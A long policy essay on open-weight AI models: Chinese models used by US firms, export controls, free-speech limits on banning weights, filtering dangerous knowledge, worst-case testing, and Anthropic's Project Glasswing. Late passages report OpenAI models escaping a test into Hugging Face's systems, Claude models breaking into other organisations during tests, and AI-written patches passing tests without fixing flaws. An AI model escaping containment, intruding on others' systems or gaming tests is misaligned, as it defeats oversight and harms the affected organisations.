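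The committees examined three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. According to the committees, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one.

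The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee compare this with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. Congress was warned about both companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models could be worse, because users can alter and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

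The comparison is only partly convincing. A carrier with Huawei equipment needs spare parts and updates from Huawei, whereas Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen if Alibaba disappeared. The chairmen themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months, but removing the telecoms equipment took years. Companies may still become dependent on future versions, and the committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also warn that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, a risk that remains when the model runs on an American server.

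The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings:

- build an American alternative;
- find out which models are running;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on illicit extraction, meaning covert distillation;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

The list has no heading for a ban on publishing weights. Most of it concerns dependence on China, which is a separate problem from proliferation, because a criminal could still download Qwen even if Airbnb replaced it with an American model.

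The committees describe one case of criminal use. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Rules about what American companies may buy would not have prevented the break-ins, though stronger defences at the banks might have.

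### How a ban would work

If Congress banned publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, or required a licence to do so, the government would first need a test for that level and enough people to run it. It would then have to enforce the rule.

US restrictions on publishing model weights could most easily control American developers, but the strongest open-weight models in December 2026 came from elsewhere. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was almost three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban that removed Ergo and left K3.1 Pro would not have changed the gap between open-weight and closed models. If Meta or OpenAI later considered publishing a frontier model, however, a licence requirement might keep the gap from closing suddenly.

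Congress could also prohibit American websites and hosting companies from offering restricted weights, an option NTIA mentioned in 2024. Hugging Face would then have to delete its copies of K3.1 Pro, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep it and share it. They could also rename it or alter it enough that a simple comparison of files would not match it to the original.

Rules for hosting companies might accomplish more than rules about downloads. K3.1 Pro is so large that most users have to rent access. The government could require American hosts to check the identity of customers who use the most dangerous models and to watch for attacks. That would stop some unskilled criminals, but others would find a foreign host, and the rules would become less effective as smaller models caught up.

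Foreign developers are mostly beyond the reach of American restrictions. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) explain that the United States has had no legal tool for controlling weights since it dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, and that even the Framework exempted published weights. They cite Chinese legal scholars who noticed that uploading a model to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, so the export rules don't block its spread. NTIA thought that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries. Amodei says that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's participation. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten it too.

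### Whether weights are protected speech

An American developer or user could challenge a ban under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

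Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. People write source code partly for others to read, but they don't write weights by hand, and nobody can understand an argument by reading them. However, researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and a model's developers choose how it should respond.

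Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. In such cases, courts require the government to show that a rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A narrow ban on models that can help build a biological weapon might pass this test, but a ban on every Chinese model, including those used for harmless tasks, would be much harder to defend.

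The government would probably cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The Court relied on the risk that China could use the app to collect data about Americans. That reasoning fits DeepSeek's app quite well, but it doesn't fit Airbnb's use of Qwen, because Airbnb runs the model on computers in the United States. Chinese companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, but Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

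A licence raises another difficulty, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before anyone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, also from 1965, the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only with strict safeguards. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove there that the law permitted the ban. A licensing office for weights could work under similar rules. CAISI needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2, so a deadline of a month or two might be feasible for one model, though perhaps not for dozens at once.

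### Why China publishes, and whether it will stop

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more control over their publication than the US government does. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from releasing weights. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it follows that officials did not consider the risks of these models unacceptable.

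Cheung and Wang trace China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States. Epoch AI's figures for each country's share imply roughly 14%, but they count only chips located in each country, and Liang was seeking money from his audience. A company that publishes weights lets others supply the chips for running the model, and developers around the world improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

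Publishing weights also wins customers who would not trust a Chinese service. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous with R1. He said a Chinese company could not enter the American market without open weights.

The Chinese government gains influence abroad when other countries use Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen by March 2026, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on it. In July, 29 countries joined a new AI organisation based in Shanghai that promises to help poorer countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, hopes that countries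 using Chinese models will also accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Lawfare compares the strategy with China's earlier sale of subsidised telecoms equipment, which gave Chinese companies a foothold for selling other products.

Chinese officials also value models that their government, banks and army can run offline, without depending on a foreign supplier who might cut them off. This is a good reason to give Chinese users the weights, but it doesn't require publishing them online.

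In early July 2026, however, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Chinese scholars have proposed tiered controls. Under the version Chen Bing of Nankai University presented to a court roundtable in May, developers would only have to register basic models, but would need a security assessment and export approval for frontier models. The most sensitive technology would normally stay closed.

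On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or research papers have already made public, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

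The exemption protects models already released, but new releases are less protected because even a simplified licence lets officials refuse. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* sees the draft as a sign that Beijing's support for open weights may be shifting. That shift has not happened yet. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, a few weeks after the draft appeared. Chinese companies have also warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and deter foreign users, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

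Some developers may stop publishing model weights for financial reasons before regulators make them stop. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites ChinaTalk's conclusion that laboratories will not be able to afford expensive training runs and then give the results away. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media described a disagreement at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue from selling access. The Strategist expects some Chinese models to be open and others closed.

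A serious cyberattack on China could change official thinking faster. Webster thinks hacking might lead to a crackdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because China already monitors its internet closely. In August he partly attributed the lack of a crackdown to American and British tests that had found Kimi K3 far behind American models at hacking. Four months later K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which weakens that reason for waiting.

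### Publishing a model without the dangerous knowledge

A developer might not have to choose between publishing a model and withholding it if they can make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the open-model nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other research groups.

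They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the specialised knowledge useful for biological weapons. First, a computer program searched the training documents for suspicious terms. A small AI classifier then examined the flagged documents and removed those it judged dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and compared them with an otherwise similar model that had seen everything:

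6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

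The result was impressive, but the attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a government laboratory could do far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody gave it to them, for example through a search tool. The models were small, too. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 250 times as much compute to train Kimi K2.5, and a model of that size might infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless biology. The questions were multiple-choice or similar, so they measured knowledge and not whether anyone could make a weapon.

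Later experiments have had mixed results. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025 that filtering cut a model's above-chance score on questions about dangerous weapons by a third without noticeably hurting its other skills. This reduction is useful but leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. A modest amount of further training restored some of the missing ability.

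*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which steers dangerous knowledge into one chosen part of the network during training. The developer deletes that part before publishing the rest, and could keep the complete model for approved laboratories. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older removal method. The experiment used models with at most 254 million parameters, far smaller than anything a business would use. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have since done newer work on such modular training, and Amodei called that work promising in July 2026.

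These measures are better suited to preventing biological weapons than hacking. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised, and developers can leave it out without making a model useless to a doctor. But hacking draws on ordinary programming skills, which customers want. Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities, with little apparent effect.

### Testing the worst version first

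After filtering, a developer knows only what it tried to remove. To find out what remains, it has to test the model as an attacker might use it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Özcan and colleagues note that the company had delayed the release for safety reasons, and they hoped the delay would set a precedent.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make an open-weight model as dangerous as possible. The company trained one version on biological tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges. It then compared both versions with its closed o3 model and with other companies' open-weight models.

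Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the ordinary version refuses bad requests, and few attackers could match OpenAI's expertise and equipment. But OpenAI tested its own product against its own standard, and Özcan and colleagues object that such tests are voluntary and have no outside oversight. The result also shows only what OpenAI could achieve in 2025, and someone with better methods could later get more capability out of the same weights.

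Comparing a model with those already available also lets small increases in capability compound. If each new release may be 10% more capable than the best open-weight model before it, eight releases in a row could more than double capability, since 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1. A fixed limit would prevent this. Özcan and colleagues favour releasing models in tiers, with more openness for developers who can show that a release is safe, and want government institutes to help set the standards.

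A fixed limit would be easiest to defend for biological weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic and defences are slow to put in place. For hacking, the limit would have to account for models that Chinese companies have already published. Refusing to let an American developer release a model weaker than K3.1 Pro, for example, might prevent little hacking, because attackers could already use K3.1 Pro.

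## Project Glasswing: using the delay to prepare

A developer can filter and test its model before publishing the weights, but nobody can make every developer do so. Some researchers therefore accept that dangerous abilities will spread, and judge a control by how long it delays the spread and what people do with that time. Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and let selected organisations use it to repair their software first.

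### What the time is for

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people the "critical period". They want leading developers to use this time to tell governments what their models can do, and governments to then fund defences and restrict the materials an attacker would need. Some defences have drawbacks. A program that guards a network may need permission to act without human approval, and protecting people from manipulation by AI may mean monitoring their private messages.

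*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI ability to a disaster into five stages: somebody develops the ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on compute and distribution act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy, which limits the damage. Against an attack on a power grid, for example, prosecuting hackers abroad would be avoidance, repairing software flaws would be defence, and a hospital's backup generator would be remedy.

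Helen Toner's name for the delay is an "adaptation buffer". Roughly,

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

A government can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by forecasting better. Toner supports both in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but she opposes trying to keep an ability from malicious people permanently, because matching an existing model gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

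Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), have the least faith in restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* they argue that restrictions provide a delay of a few months at most, and that a government determined to enforce them would have to license models and forbid open weights. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the system. They prefer to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, which helps wherever an attack comes from. They point out that fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone can download a fuzzer, they became a core tool for defenders.

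These writers would give a government different advice. Pilz and colleagues would tell it to prepare to restrict abilities that strongly favour attackers. Toner values a delay of months or years before open models catch up, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that limiting access may help in the short run, but fear that each restriction will lead to a stricter one. The value of a delay depends largely on how much defenders can get done in a few months.

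### Who got the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, it predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project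 Glasswing* (2026).

The value of a head start depends on how much better the new model was than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate skills. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

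The advance in finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 large organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in their 2025 baseline, but they were probably spending much more on looking for them. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks its main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

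The second advantage now looks doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

So the restriction mainly held back a new ability to build exploits, while much of the defensive work depended on finding flaws, which older models could already do. Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with fuzzers fits models that find flaws well, but it is less reassuring about a model that can also turn those flaws into attacks. Defenders use exploits too, to prove that a suspected flaw is real.

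### What the project found and fixed

By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Some partners fixed them quickly. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Outsiders can't check most of this work, because companies often repair their own products without announcing it.

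The public record covers Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which began with more than 1,000 projects. Claude lists possible flaws, and six outside security firms try to reproduce them and write reports for each project's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without this check. The table combines Anthropic's November figures with earlier ones recorded by Aspen Digital, Openwall (2026) and Garrity.

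| | 22 May 2026 | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has comparable hacking abilities, around the time of the September figures. By then, maintainers had patched fewer than one in five of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the possible flaws on its list.

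Between May and November, maintainers patched just under 100 flaws a month. At that pace, the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws would take almost four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported no more. This is a crude estimate, because many of the reports are recent and some describe flaws that are harmless or don't exist. But four years is much longer than the four to seven months of "preparation time" that AISI estimated in July.

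Critics use a lower count of repairs, taken from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In November the ledger listed 217 findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure" and notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes after early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's main dashboard counts 629 flaws with a published fix, including those 217. By that count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in those two months.

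VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also seems to misread the ledger's roughly 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself recorded twice, and lists already known flaws separately, as withdrawn.

VulnCheck's broader complaint that flaws are fixed far more slowly than they are found still holds. Anthropic (2026) says much the same. It calls human checking "the rate limiting step" and admits it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed.

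It is harder to tell whether the repairs prevented attacks. VulnCheck found that only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic had been exploited, and doubts that the rest are much use to attackers. But the number might also be low because many patches arrived in time, or because attackers had easier ways in.

Attackers still used AI while Mythos Preview was withheld. Aspen Digital reports that in May Google caught an attacker using an exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. In July the security firm Sysdig described what it considered the first documented ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. A delay is also less useful if withheld models escape during it. OpenAI's own models escaped from a test in July and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude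 models had broken into other organisations.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

A company can search thousands of projects for flaws at once by running more copies of a model, but each repair usually has to go through someone who knows that program. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

In October Anthropic tried to work around its bottleneck with a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked for everything. This gets warnings out faster but gives maintainers more work. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he found that 19 were not security flaws and six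 were minor, while nine still needed assessment.

Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for findings that turn out to be real does not necessarily contradict that result. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that the outside firms had examined, about 17% of the total. It also counts real flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer will probably never fix. It may be a fair measure of whether Claude finds genuine faults, but maintainers need to know how many reports deserve their time.

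AI could also write the patches, but so far it does this less reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the program's other behaviour correct. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the exploits, or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The sample was small, and simpler repairs may go better. But a maintainer can't safely accept an AI-written patch without reading it, which takes much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

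A published patch then has to reach users. According to Aspen Digital, organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, knows attackers are using. By one count, attackers begin exploiting flaws less than a day after disclosure on average. Because AI can now turn a published fix into an exploit, each fix also puts users at greater risk until they install it.

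In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, which may help with some of this. The fund will pay for patching widely used projects, automating repairs, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026). The redesigns could matter most in the long run because they spare maintainers from finding and fixing each flaw separately, but they will probably take longer than a few months.

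### Who is left out

All 11 launch partners are based in the United States, and most are large companies with their own security teams. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices remain poorly defended. Open-source repairs reach some of them indirectly. For example, one of the flaws Claude found was in DHIS2, software that many poorer countries use to manage health data. But each health ministry still needs someone to install the update, and probably nobody has searched for flaws in the programs its own staff wrote.

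Old equipment is harder to protect. If the maker of a hospital scanner or factory controller has gone out of business or stopped issuing updates, finding another flaw in the machine does not lead to a patch. The owner has to replace the machine or disconnect it from the network, and a few months is rarely enough to do that across a hospital system, let alone a country.

Giving everybody a powerful model would not solve this either. Aspen Digital warns that without people to check the results, such a programme "delivers noise without signal". It wants the US government to give infrastructure operators worked examples and training along with the tools. An executive order of June 2026 told CISA to make security tools easier to get, and in July the government announced a clearinghouse to coordinate how flaws are handled. Even so, Aspen Digital finds that the government has put restricting models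 ahead of helping infrastructure operators defend themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation. The executive branch can restrict a model by giving orders to one company, but protecting thousands of hospitals requires Congress to find money, agencies to cooperate, and local managers to change how they work. Their preferred policy therefore depends on the kind of government action they think the United States is bad at.

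### Whether the method works for biology

Bernardi and colleagues' categories apply to biology as well. The table sorts into them some measures that they, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggest.

| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Prosecute attackers across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials |
| Defence | Repair flaws | Stockpile protective equipment, develop broad vaccines in advance |
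| Remedy | Backup power, recovery drills | Detect outbreaks early, produce treatments quickly |

Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic because an attacker who gets instructions from a model still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment, and master practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Each step gives defenders a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity.

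Screening is probably the nearest biological equivalent of a software patch, since a company can improve its checks without waiting for a new medicine. Glasswing's method could help improve them. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to expose gaps before criminals find them. But screening protects people only if suppliers everywhere do it, and a list of known threats may miss a new one.

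Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but open-weight models now take less time to match closed ones at hacking. Most of the world's population then had to wait for doses.

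Biological defenders also can't publish what they find as freely. Anthropic's ledger first shows only a coded fingerprint of each flaw, which proves that the company had found the flaw but doesn't help attackers. Anthropic publishes the details later, usually after maintainers have had time to release a fix. A design for a dangerous virus might never be safe to reveal, because people can't patch their bodies against it.

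Work on the slow defences therefore has to begin before anyone knows which disease they will be used against. Toner's suggestions include drugs that work against many viruses and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Both would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having this ability. Waiting to start until an open-weight model matches them would waste most of the time available.

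### When there is no time to adapt

Societies have often adapted to dangers only after suffering harm. Britain took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger, and early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage before software makers improved their defences. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone learned from it. Critics say that planning to adapt to such harms amounts to accepting the first disaster.

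Toner agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic and that adaptation might fail, but she argues that a permanent ban would also fail because the ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Kapoor and Narayanan add that society will be worse prepared if it relies on a ban that then fails.

These are good replies to anyone who wants restrictions instead of defences, but they don't show that longer restrictions are useless. Suppose a country needs five years to build a good system for making vaccines quickly, and open-weight models are six months behind. That delay covers a tenth of the time needed. Holding back the dangerous ability for another two years would cover half. For biology, then, the most sensible position seems to be that of Pilz and colleagues, who would restrict the few abilities that give attackers a lasting advantage while building defences. For hacking, where defenders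 can fix a lot within months, a short delay and more help for maintainers would probably achieve more than a long, leaky ban.

The argument for adaptation is weakest if the danger comes from the AI system itself. Toner excludes that case because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that defenders may be unable to use the most advanced model if they can't control it. Delaying that model's release would still give researchers time to look for ways to control it, but would not give hospitals or software companies anything to patch.
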